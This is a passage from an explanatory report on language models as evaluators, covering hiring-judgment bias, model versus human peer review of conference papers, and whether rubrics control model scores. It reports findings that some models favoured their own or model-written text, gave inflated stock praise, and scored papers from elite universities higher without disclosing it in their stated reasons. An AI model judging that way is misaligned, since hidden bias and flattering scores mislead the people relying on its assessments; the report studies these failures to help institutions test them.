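| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The paper concludes that both methods cut the preference by more than half, but the instruction did so only for Llama. The vote worked better, possibly because the two small models were voting almost at random. If two of three voters choose at random, the third voter's choice wins three-quarters of the time, which halves any net preference it has. This would reduce GPT-4o's 82 points to 41, but it would also halve a preference for better-qualified candidates. The two small models showed almost no preference based on who had written a summary, and the experiment doesn't show whether they could recognise a good one.

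Kharchenko and colleagues reduced the average gap from 0.67 to 0.60 points by instructing the models not to penalise hedging. Adding examples and asking the models to explain their scoring brought it to 0.52. Further training brought it to 0.23, but only in the five models the researchers could train, which didn't include Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the largest gap. Those five started at 0.55, so training reduced their gap by 59%, rather than the 66% the paper reports.

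Before adopting any of these methods, an employer should test the judge on pairs like those of Castleman and colleagues to check whether it still picks the better-qualified candidate.

### When clarity and fluency are merits

In one of their examples for the models, Kharchenko and colleagues pair a candidate who "learned about your recent expansion" with one who believes they "saw something about a recent expansion." The prompt tells the models to rate the two equally. But the second candidate seems to remember less, so an interviewer who ignored the hedge would lose information about how well each had prepared.

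How a judge should score a hedge depends on whether the hedge matches what the person knows. Kharchenko and colleagues note that hedges are valued in scientific writing, while interviewers often take them as a sign of uncertainty. A tester could write hedged and confident versions of both correct and incorrect answers. A judge meant to assess knowledge should penalise a confident mistake more than a hedged one. If confidence raises the scores of correct and incorrect answers equally, the judge is rewarding tone.

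Clear writing is a merit in a language exam or an application for an editing job. It also matters in a research paper, because other researchers have to understand the work to use it. Marie's job is to write code for a client, so the elegance of her summary should count for little, although the client might reasonably want her to explain a problem clearly.

Fluent writing is also poor evidence of an applicant's own ability if a model may have written it. Human employers may reward it anyway. Xu and colleagues cite Wiles and colleagues (2025), who found that algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. A model that prefers polished résumés may therefore match employers' standards while still selecting partly for access to a writing tool.

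An institution that wants to reward clarity can measure how much clearer a rewrite is by giving the original to one group of readers and the rewrite to another, then asking both groups the same questions about the content. If readers of the rewrite answer more accurately or more quickly, some of the higher score the model gave it is deserved. If they do no better, the model is rewarding style that doesn't help readers understand the text.

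## Comparing model reviews of research papers with human reviews

There is no answer key for which research papers deserve acceptance, so testers compare a model's reviews with those of the community it would review for. They can compare which papers the model and the human reviewers favour, how they use the rating scale and which faults they raise. A model can match the human reviewers on one of these and differ on the others. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can match them.

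### How often human reviewers disagree

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014 the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (26%), according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the actual rate of 22.7%, would disagree on

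2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%.

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. Suppose that each average combines a judgment that all reviewers share with independent noise. A model that knew the shared judgment exactly would then have a correlation with one committee's average of

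√0.59 ≈ 0.77.

A model that reaches 0.6 therefore predicts a committee's scores about as well as another committee does. The shared judgment may still be inaccurate, because reviewers can share a taste for fashionable topics.

### Three hundred papers from ICLR 2026

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, made all three comparisons on papers submitted to ICLR, which accepts most successful papers as posters and a few as talks, known as orals. They took 100 talks, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from sets matched by topic, to reduce the effect of any model's bias toward certain topics. They removed the decisions from the files and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review every paper once, without web search. The prompt included ICLR's reviewer guidance and its scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, on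 which 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it.

| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, poster | Median, talk | Accepted paper outscores rejected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 | 69% |

The last column, calculated from the published test values, shows how often a randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. The paper states that these tests covered 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but the test values and p-values fit only 100 and 50. Some of the analysis may therefore have used half the sample, so the percentages are calculated from the smaller numbers.

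All three models' ratings clearly separated accepted from rejected papers, though less sharply than the human reviewers' ratings did. The human ratings had an advantage because the area chairs read them before recommending decisions. A model that judged papers as well as the reviewers would still do worse on this comparison, since its ratings didn't influence the decisions. The human ratings were also averaged across several reviewers, which removes some noise, while each model gave a single rating. A fairer baseline would be one extra human reviewer per paper whose rating the area chairs never saw.

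### Why the models did not separate posters from talks

None of the models rated talks significantly higher than posters, while human ratings clearly differed between the two. The models may fail to detect a paper's importance, or their ratings may not reflect the community's taste. The way they used the rating scale could also have hidden a preference, or the human distinction could be too noisy for anyone else to reproduce.

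The NeurIPS experiment supports the last of these. The two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or "spotlights", a lesser distinction, and only three papers were on both lists. Based on the published counts, the other committee accepted 52% of the papers that one committee had singled out, hardly more than the 49% it accepted of those the first had made posters. An independent human committee would therefore have struggled to separate the groups too. ICLR 2026 was even more selective, choosing about 1.6% of submissions for talks, compared with about 3% singled out at NeurIPS. The human ratings at ICLR may separate talks from posters so well partly because high ratings helped papers become talks.

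The scale is a less convincing explanation. It could make the medians equal, because a single rating near the threshold has to be 4, 6 or 8, while an average of several can be 5.33. For example, a judge who gave a third of the posters a 4, a quarter of the talks an 8 and everything else a 6 would have averages of 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks, the same as the human medians, but a median of 6 for both. However, the researchers compared all the ratings, not just the medians. This judge's talks would win 75% of comparisons with posters, counting ties as half, and the researchers' test would very probably have detected that.

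The test could still have missed a weaker preference for talks, because with 50 papers in each group it could reliably detect one only if talks won about 65% of comparisons. Claude's ratings are slight evidence of such a preference, since they separated rejected papers more sharply from talks than from posters.

Separate evidence suggests that models judge significance poorly. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of another conference, AAAI-26, planted 783 errors in published papers and checked whether their review system mentioned them. It caught 76% of errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. Authors and reviewers who commented on its real reviews most often complained that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. That system could search the web, but the models in the ICLR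 comparison couldn't, so they had to judge novelty from the paper and what they had learned in training.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez caution that their result shows a lack of alignment with ICLR's decisions, not an inability to recognise excellent work. A tester could check which explanation is right by showing a model two papers on the same topic, one accepted as a talk and one as a poster, and asking which deserves the talk. New human reviewers who don't know the decisions would answer the same question. If they picked the talk 80% of the time and the model did so 55% of the time, the model would be missing something that people can see. If both picked it only 55% of the time, the model's low score would be weak evidence that it can't recognise excellent work, since people could barely tell the papers apart either.

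### Leniency and stock praise

GPT-5.4 and Claude rated rejected papers about as strictly as human reviewers did and were somewhat harsher on talks. Gemini was more generous in every group and gave 16 rejected papers an 8. None of the models gave a score of 0 or 10, though human reviewers gave both.

Other models have been much more lenient. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three of them review 50 ICLR 2026 papers, 21 accepted and 29 rejected. They used the versions that reviewers had seen, because authors often fix faults in later versions. The last column of the table shows how many reviews included phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution".

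| Reviewer | Average, accepted | Average, rejected | Correlation with human average | Stock praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.18 | 3.65 | – | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 | 94% |

GPT-5 rated even the rejected papers above the threshold on average. Its ratings still had a correlation of 0.62 with the human reviews, about as high as the correlation between two NeurIPS committees, although with only 50 papers the 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.77. A conference that accepted a fixed share of papers could use GPT-5's ranking, since it wouldn't matter that the ratings were high overall. Ranking the papers this way wouldn't help with Llama or Qwen, whose ratings contained almost no information about which papers the human reviewers preferred.

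The counts of stock praise are harder to interpret because the models wrote much longer reviews. GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human reviews 454, so GPT-5 had many more chances to use a stock phrase and probably praised less per word than people did. Length explains less of the difference for Llama, because its reviews were about four times as long as the human ones and nearly all of them contained stock praise.

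*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an older model. GPT-4o gave ICLR 2025 papers almost nothing but 6s and 7s, regardless of how good human reviewers thought they were. It was less lenient when it acted as area chair. After reading the human reviews of 230 papers, it recommended accepting only 44, all of which were among the 107 that the real area chairs accepted.

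Reviewers who use a model for help still choose the final rating themselves. Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and found that those with signs of model-written text rated human-written papers about 0.24 points higher than those without. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points for weak papers and disappeared for strong ones. The overall difference was slightly larger for papers written with a model's help, mostly because more of those papers were weak.

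The higher ratings may come from the reviewers rather than the models, since a reviewer in a hurry may both use a model and avoid writing a harsh review. The organisers of ICML 2026 came closer to isolating the cause by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to a policy that banned models or one that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. The experiment tested the policies, not the use of models, so its results could understate the effect of using one. If the permissive policy raised use by 40 percentage points and using a model raised a reviewer's score by 0.25 points, the average score would rise by only 0.1.

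### The faults each side raises

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared criticisms by converting each one into an embedding and sorting similar ones into 14 groups. Models and human reviewers shared several major themes. Models more often criticized papers for missing comparisons with baselines (existing methods that a new one should beat), while human reviewers more often raised how much computing a method needs. The boundaries between groups are partly a matter of choice, because the usual statistical check did not indicate a clear number of groups.

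These counts show what model and human reviewers mention, not how much each point affects their ratings. Nearly any paper could include one more baseline, so a reviewer can list that fault without lowering the rating. The prompt also repeated ICLR's guidance to list points as comprehensively as possible. A model follows that advice easily, but a volunteer may leave out anything that wouldn't change the decision. To measure how much a point matters, a tester could remove one baseline comparison or the section on computing cost from a paper, then compare how far the model's rating and the human ratings fall.

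Fichtl and colleagues measured how many of the human reviewers' criticisms a model also raised. They used GPT-5.5 to divide the reviews into separate concerns and match those concerns across reviews. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, while a typical human review covered 27% of those raised by the other human reviewers. But GPT-5's reviews made a median of 36 points each, compared with 11 for human reviews. When the researchers limited each review to the number of weaknesses in an average human review, the difference in coverage nearly disappeared.

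GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns classified as essential and 12% of the minor ones, which suggests that it did more than list every possible fault. The measure doesn't show whether its additional points were correct. Some may be real faults that every human reviewer missed, and others may be false criticisms that authors would have to spend time answering. The AAAI-26 test with planted errors also doesn't measure how many false faults a system reports, only how many real ones it finds.

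GPT-5 proposed an action for every weakness it raised, and human reviewers did so for 69% of theirs. The models more often asked for new experiments or analyses, while human reviewers more often asked for clarification or changes to the text. If authors have to satisfy the models, revising a paper could take considerably more work.

### Preferring a review and trusting its rating

A different test is to have readers judge which review is better. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared 134 paid human reviews of 124 scholarly papers with reviews by Claude Opus. GPT-5.5 preferred the Claude review in every pair, and three former journal editors preferred it in 87% of their judgments. The editors read only ten pairs, so the 87% figure is imprecise. The human reviewers were well-paid experts,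 which makes this a tougher comparison than the volunteer reviews used in most studies.

A model can write a good critique of a paper and still give it a rating that is of little use. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 score the quality of the ICLR reviews from 1 to 7. Qwen's reviews averaged 5.8 and the human reviews 3.5, although Qwen's ratings of the papers barely distinguished accepted from rejected ones. GPT-5 also gave its own reviews 6.7, which may partly reflect self-preference. An editor could reasonably use Qwen to list a paper's possible faults, but not to decide which papers to accept.

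Others object to having a single standard. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks the Harvard paper overclaims, and describes critics' fear that review prompts would lock in whatever view of a discipline was dominant when someone wrote them. King himself asks, "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" Disagreement between human committees is unfair to individual authors, but it gives an unusual paper another chance elsewhere. If every journal used the same model, a paper that didn't fit its standard would probably face the same objection at each one.

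### Model-written text in the human baseline

Some of the "human" reviews in these comparisons probably came from models. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Pangram benefits from such findings, but a similar test labelled nearly all the reviews from 2022 as human, which suggests that false alarms were rare.

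If that 21% was spread randomly across papers, about 61% of papers with four reviews had at least one model-written review (1 − 0.79⁴). Both ICLR 2026 studies used such reviews as their human baseline, which probably made the models look more similar to people than they are, particularly in the faults they raised.

Testers could discard reviews that a detector flags as model-written, or use papers from 2022 or earlier. But a model may have been trained on the published reviews of older papers, which is why Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5. New reviews from people who agree to work without a model would solve both problems but cost more.

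### How conferences and journals use and restrict models

AAAI-26 has made the most extensive use of model reviews. Its system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI. The system examined each paper in five stages, including two that could run code and one that could search the literature, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers, so its standard of merit could influence decisions only through the faults it raised.

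In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Participants rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. They knew which reviews came from the system and chose whether to respond, so the answers may not represent everyone's view. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

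Other conferences have left people to judge the papers and offered tools to help reviewers or authors. At ICLR 2025, a tool suggested improvements to reviews that reviewers had already written. Thakkar and colleagues (2026), whom Biswas and colleagues cite, studied this in a large randomized trial. Such a tool can make a review clearer or more specific, but by then the reviewer has formed an opinion of the paper. ICML 2026 offered authors feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline, and Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues write in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that nobody involved in reviewing could see the feedback. Since March 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for language-technology conferences, has encouraged reviewers to try a support tool called REVAS, as it explains in *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May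 cycle* (2026).

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS planned an experiment that randomly assigns volunteers to review without help, with a model they can use freely, or with a model and more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them, which avoids one weakness of the AAAI survey. The conference also records what reviewers ask the model, so researchers can see whether reviewers use it to check a proof or to form their opinion.

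In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules on reviewers' use of AI at 111 venues. Of the 63 conferences on AI and language technology, 51% allowed some use, 21% prohibited it and 27% had no policy. Of the 48 leading medical journals, 58% prohibited it and only one had no policy. Nearly all the medical journals that allowed some use still barred reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

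Confidentiality is the main reason for banning AI tools in peer review. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* prohibits reviewers from using them because an uploaded manuscript could end up in a model's training data. The ban includes private systems, partly because the journal can't check which system a reviewer has used. Restrictions are hard to enforce. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of the reviewers assigned to a policy that banned models admitted using one, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it did not allow.

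## Whether the written rubric controls the score

An institution that lets a model mark essays or review papers can give it a rubric, hoping the written standard will replace the unstated one. The rubric controls the score if improving a listed quality raises the score by as much as the rubric implies, and changing anything else has no effect. Testers have checked this by asking models for their criteria, comparing models' reasons with those of human raters, and changing the calculations inside a model.

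### Rubrics that a model writes for itself

Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, asked Mixtral, an older open model from Mistral, to write rubrics for 12 middle-school science questions. In one question, a girl cools one dish of water, heats another, leaves a third at room temperature and drops a red-coated sweet into each. Students explain what happens to the particles. The human-written rubric has four rules, including that answers should name both the water and the dye particles and state that they move faster in warmer water.

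The researchers varied the help that Mixtral received. For each rubric, they calculated the share of Mixtral's rules that matched a human rule and the share of human rules that Mixtral recovered. They combined these into an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match. They then had Mixtral grade 100 answers to each question using each rubric.

| Rubric | Match with the human rules (F1) | Grading accuracy |
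|---|---|---|
| Mixtral's, after one example rubric from another question | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, after 11 example rubrics | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| Mixtral's, after 11 examples and a description of each grade | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| Mixtral's, after 11 examples and some graded answers | 0.35 | 48.4% |
| Human | 1.00 | 50.4% |
| None | – | 34.8% |

Giving Mixtral graded answers made its rubrics less like the human ones. It started to write rules such as "The model shows the water molecules before and after heating," where "the model" is the student's own account of the particles. A student can satisfy that rule without understanding heat. In the University of Georgia's *AI may speed up the grading process for teachers* (2025), Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, describes a similar shortcut in grading. He says that if a student mentions a rise in temperature, the language model treats this as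 evidence that the student knows the particles move faster, which a teacher couldn't infer from the answer.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.94 between how closely a rubric matches the human rules and how accurate the grading is. But it comes from only six conditions, and four of the five rubrics gave accuracies within 2 points of each other. The keyword rubric did nearly as well as the human one, presumably because students who use the right words usually understand the physics. It would probably do worse once students learned which words to include.

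Wu and colleagues describe the rubrics Mixtral wrote as the ones that models use to assign scores. However, Mixtral wrote them in one task and received them as instructions in another, so they show what it can write, not what it would have applied anyway. Without a rubric, its accuracy was 34.8%, which is about what guessing would achieve, since the researchers tested equal numbers of answers at each grade and most tasks had three grades. Yet after seeing a single example from another question, Mixtral could write about 70% of the human rules, so it could state criteria that it apparently didn't apply until someone put them in the prompt. Misplaced thresholds between the grades could also explain part of the low accuracy.

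### Comparing the reasons behind scores

A tester can also ask a model to justify each score and compare its reasons with a human rater's. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) makes this comparison using emails that 30 American college students wrote in Chinese. Seven models and two certified raters scored the emails from 0 to 6. The researchers converted the models' reasons and one rater's reasons into embeddings and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 is the closest match.

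GPT-4o's scores agreed with this rater's about as well as the second rater's did (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86 versus 0.87). The scores from OpenAI's o1 agreed less well (0.66). But when each model gave the same score as the rater, o1's reasons were more similar to the rater's (0.60) than GPT-4o's were (0.45).

In Hua and colleagues' figures, six of the seven models gave reasons slightly closer to the rater's when their scores differed by one point than when they matched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the average similarity was 0.62 with scores one point apart and 0.57 with matching scores. Hua and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasons were more similar when the scores matched. The differences are small and the samples tiny, so the safest reading is that similar scores and similar reasons were largely unrelated.

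The measure is also crude. Before comparing the reasons, the researchers deleted all non-English characters, which would have removed any Chinese phrases a rater quoted as evidence. They also deleted function words using a standard list that includes "not", so "coherent" and "not coherent" may have become identical. The study has no baseline, because the second rater's reasons weren't available. A tester could create one by comparing the model's reason for one essay with the rater's reason for a different essay. If the similarity were still about 0.45, it would reflect only the shared vocabulary of the rubric.

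### Why a plausible reason may not be the cause

Even a reason identical to a teacher's may not explain the model's score. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it gives the score first, the reason can't have influenced the score. If the reason comes first, it can influence the score, but the score may also depend on things the reason doesn't mention. For instance, Gemini rated papers from highly ranked universities higher but never mentioned those universities in its reviews.

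People, too, often can't accurately report what drove their decisions, according to a classic paper by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) cited in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (2026). Talsania, Shah and Dhage, who wrote the 2026 paper, looked for this in 400 assessments of school essays. Ten tutors had scored the essays on ten criteria and marked passages as evidence. The researchers reconstructed each total score from the criteria and passages. Removing criteria changed the reconstructed score substantially, while removing the marked passages hardly changed it. The researchers suggest that the tutors may have decided on the scores first and then chosen passages to justify them.

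Their formula makes this result almost inevitable. It gives every passage the score of its criterion and then takes the average. If a tutor gives the plot 3 out of 4 and marks four passages, the formula averages four scores of 0.75. Removing three of the passages leaves the average at 0.75. The result is therefore very little evidence of how the tutors reached their scores.

Editing the essay is a better test, because if the stated reason is right, fixing that flaw should raise the score. Suppose a model gives the essay on the car-free town centre 4 out of 6 and explains that the essay doesn't address any objections. The tester adds a paragraph answering an objection to one copy, corrects only the spelling in another, and submits each copy several times. If the first copy still scores 4 but the second scores 5, the stated reason was wrong or at least incomplete.

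### Probing and steering a model

With an open model, a tester can also examine the model's calculations. As the model reads a text, each layer turns the previous layer's output into new lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple regression trained to predict something, such as a teacher's score, from the activations. If its predictions are accurate on texts not used in training, the activations contain information about the teacher's score. But the model may not use that information, so a probe can't show what causes the model's own score.

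Steering tests for a cause by changing the activations. For grammar, it works as follows.

1. Record the activations for several good essays and for copies with worse grammar.
2. Subtract the average for the damaged copies from the average for the originals. The result is a direction that represents better grammar.
3. Add some of this direction to the activations while the model grades a damaged essay.
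4. Measure how much the score changes.
5. Repeat with the direction for another criterion, such as vocabulary.

Huang and colleagues did this with 25 open models and the damaged essays described earlier. They probed the models with 75 responses from the same Taiwanese English test, each with an overall score from human raters. The table shows how much of the variation in those scores a probe could predict from each model's most informative layer.

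| Task | Average length | Responses | Variation predicted (average) | Models significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 47 words | 21 | 43% | 9 of 25 |
| Emails expressing an opinion | 117 words | 24 | 63% | 22 of 25 |
| Essays | 214 words | 30 | 77% | 25 of 25 |

The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, but their significance tests correct for this. The information also usually faded towards the last layer, just before the model writes its score, with a median drop of 34%.

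In the two longer tasks, the criteria had partly separate directions. The directions for grammar and vocabulary had a similarity of 0.49, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and the similarity between grammar and relevance of the argument was −0.10. In the short answers, grammar was indistinguishable from spelling and punctuation. This may be partly because some of the misspelled versions also lost capital letters.

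### What the 2% advantage means

To measure the effect of steering, Huang and colleagues calculated each model's expected score from the probability it gave each possible score. A model that gives a 3 and a 4 equal probability has an expected score of 3.5. Steering with a criterion's own direction raised the expected score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points for all six criteria except relevance of the argument.

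If a model handled each criterion separately, the grammar direction should presumably help an essay with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction. On average, the matching direction did better by only 0.0074 points, or about 2% of its effect. The advantage was equally small in the seven models whose own scores agreed best with human raters. Noise may have hidden some of the advantage, because each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of texts. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the advantage was 8.3%.

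Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria don't work as independent controls, but their test tracked only an overall score, and a grader who kept the criteria perfectly separate could produce the same result. Suppose a teacher averages four marks and gives an essay with damaged grammar 2 for grammar and 5 for everything else, for an average of 4.25. Raising either the grammar mark or the vocabulary mark by one point brings the average to 4.5. The matching direction should do better only if the other criteria have little room to improve, but the originals for the two longer tasks had scored 5 out of 6, which left room for improvement.

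A more informative test would be to ask the model for a separate mark on each criterion, then check whether the grammar direction changes the grammar mark more than the vocabulary mark.

They also found better evidence of a shared control. When they removed the component common to all the directions in a task, what remained no longer raised the score. Most of the effect of "better grammar" therefore seems to have come from something closer to "better text". Spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect, which fits a preference for surface features but doesn't prove one.

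All 25 models were base models, without the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The largest had 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a seventh as many as Llama 3.1 70B, which Kucia and colleagues tested with rubrics from the outside. The base models' scores also correlated weakly with human scores, with a median correlation of 0.41. The models that schools use are trained to follow instructions, so they may follow a rubric much more closely. Repeating the experiment on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether post-training has this effect.

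### The halo effect

Human raters don't keep criteria entirely separate either. In the halo effect, a rater's general impression makes the scores on separate criteria more similar, so a teacher who likes an essay may give its grammar a higher mark than it deserves. Huang and colleagues cite Engelhard (1994) and Myford and Wolfe (2004) on this effect in ratings of writing. A model with one shared control may therefore have failed to separate the rubric's criteria, or it may have reproduced how people use rubrics. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the 75 responses had only overall human scores.

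A high correlation between criteria isn't enough to prove a halo effect, because students with good grammar often do have a larger vocabulary. Editing solves this problem too, and it works with models whose activations are hidden. Suppose a model gives an essay 5 for grammar and 4 for argument. After the tester damages only the grammar, the marks fall to 3 and 3.5. The spillover is

(4 − 3.5) / (5 − 3) = 25%.

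Some spillover is fair, since bad grammar can make an argument hard to follow. The tester should therefore have human raters mark the same two versions and compare their spillover with the model's. A model with 25% spillover isn't unusual if trained raters have 30%, although a school may still want less.

The order of the marks can also contribute to the halo effect. When a model gives all its marks in one answer, the grammar mark it has already written can affect its mark for the argument. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found that models tended to agree more closely with human raters when they scored each criterion separately. That doesn't prove the halo effect was smaller, but a tester can measure the spillover under both methods. Separate requests use more computation because the model has to process the essay again for each criterion.

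### Confining the model to one sub-score

A scoring system can enforce some separation between criteria when a rubric in the prompt can't guarantee it. Huang and colleagues describe one such system, used in the Duolingo English Test, which universities use in admissions. The test's designers divide writing ability into components and let each rating from a language model affect only one of them, so they can measure how much each component contributes to the total. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai write in a 2026 report, quoted by Huang and colleagues, that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability."

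This design limits how much a wrong rating can change the total score. If relevance made up 15% of the total (an invented figure), the worst possible error in the model's relevance rating could change the total by only 15% of the scale. But a model asked only about relevance may still rate fluent answers higher, so testers also have to check each rating with controlled edits.

The main drawback is that someone must define and weight every component in advance, and a strength that belongs to none of them adds nothing to the score. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that Duolingo's commitment to automatically generating and scoring questions limits how fully its test can represent academic English. The report compares the test with the TOEFL and comes from ETS, which owns the TOEFL and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The concern is still reasonable,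 because a task such as combining several long texts into one argument is harder to divide into narrow ratings.

### Inferring a rubric from past judgments

An institution without an adequate rubric can try to extract one from its past decisions. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method for extracting rubrics for judging chatbot answers. It starts with pairs of answers in which people or another model preferred one to the other.

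1. A language model reads a pair and writes criteria that explain the preference.
2. A judge applies those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises them, up to a fixed number of times.
3. The program collects the criteria from many pairs and selects a varied set, leaving out those that repeat others.
4. The model organises the selected criteria under a few headings.

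The third step converts each criterion into an embedding. If E is the table of embeddings for a set of n criteria and ε a fixed tolerance, the program looks for a set with a high value of

½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n)).

The determinant (det) grows when the embeddings point in different directions and shrinks when two of them are nearly the same. Dividing by n means that a repetitive criterion can lower the total, and the program uses this to decide when to stop. It stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria under five headings.

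With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on one preference benchmark rose from 74.4% to 80.9%, compared with 78.2% for a model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs. Averaged across four benchmarks, the rubric raised Qwen's accuracy from 81.8% to 84.6%, compared with 84.5% for an earlier method of inferring principles and 82.3% for a general prompt written by people. These results show that a short written rubric can capture much of what separates good chatbot answers from bad ones, but they don't show that Auto-Rubric is clearly better than the earlier method.

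Rubrics inferred from human preferences and from another model's preferences worked almost equally well (84.6% and 84.4%). Xie and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But the method may mostly recover general advice, such as being accurate and clear, which would be a problem for a school or employer that wants its own standard in writing. The institution should check whether its rubric predicts its decisions better than a rubric inferred from another institution's decisions does.

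The second step can't separate qualities that occur together. If the successful applicants at a bank had better grades and played lacrosse, a criterion based on either would pass the check. The tester should therefore try the rubric on decisions the program wasn't given. Xie and colleagues propose three measures for each criterion: how often it favours one side, how often it is right when it does, and how much accuracy falls without it.

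An institution may not want to use a rubric even if it is accurate. From the decisions of the firms that Lauren Rivera studied, the method could infer a preference for rowing and lacrosse, or describe it more respectably as "polish". A firm that saw this preference in writing could remove it. If nobody reviews the rubric, the preference becomes official policy when it had only been a habit.

### What a rubric loses when the standard is tacit

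A rubric helps a model match human scores most reliably when the people giving those scores used it too. *Grade Like a Human* (2024) found that a more detailed rubric significantly improved a model's scoring on one set of student answers but made it worse on another. The human graders had followed the rubrics for the first set. The second set came with no grading criteria, so a program generated the detailed rubric afterwards. The researchers suggest that this rubric constrained the model too much on questions it could already answer. The human graders may also have applied a different standard.

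Even when people follow a rubric, the points it assigns to a criterion can differ from the weight that criterion has in practice. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three raters used a 100-point Korean rubric with 16 criteria to score six student essays and 24 essays by language models. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, and about 45% of that gap came from two criteria, spelling conventions and appropriate register (the level of formality). The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings, so that criterion helped separate models from students but couldn't distinguish one model's essay from another's. With only six student essays, the size of the gap is uncertain.

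The unwritten parts of a standard often depend on context. A teacher may forgive an error because the pupil attempted a difficult sentence. On Lamont's panels, the meaning of originality depended on the discipline. A rubric that defined originality as a new method would be easier to apply, but it would leave out a quality the historians value. Panelists can also correct one another as they go, without waiting for someone to rewrite a rubric.

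A written standard gives a rejected candidate something to challenge. A student can more easily show that an essay meets the third criterion than argue with an overall impression. Whether this benefit justifies using a rubric depends partly on how much good work the rubric undervalues, which an institution can measure before giving the rubric to a model. It can ask one group of experienced judges to rank a sample of work without the rubric and a second group to score the same work with it. A third group, also ranking without the rubric, would show how much judges disagree even when they use the same method. If the essays that drop furthest under the rubric share a quality, such as humour or an unusual structure, the institution can add a criterion for it or send such essays to a person.

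## Whether high scores predict good work, and what the law asks

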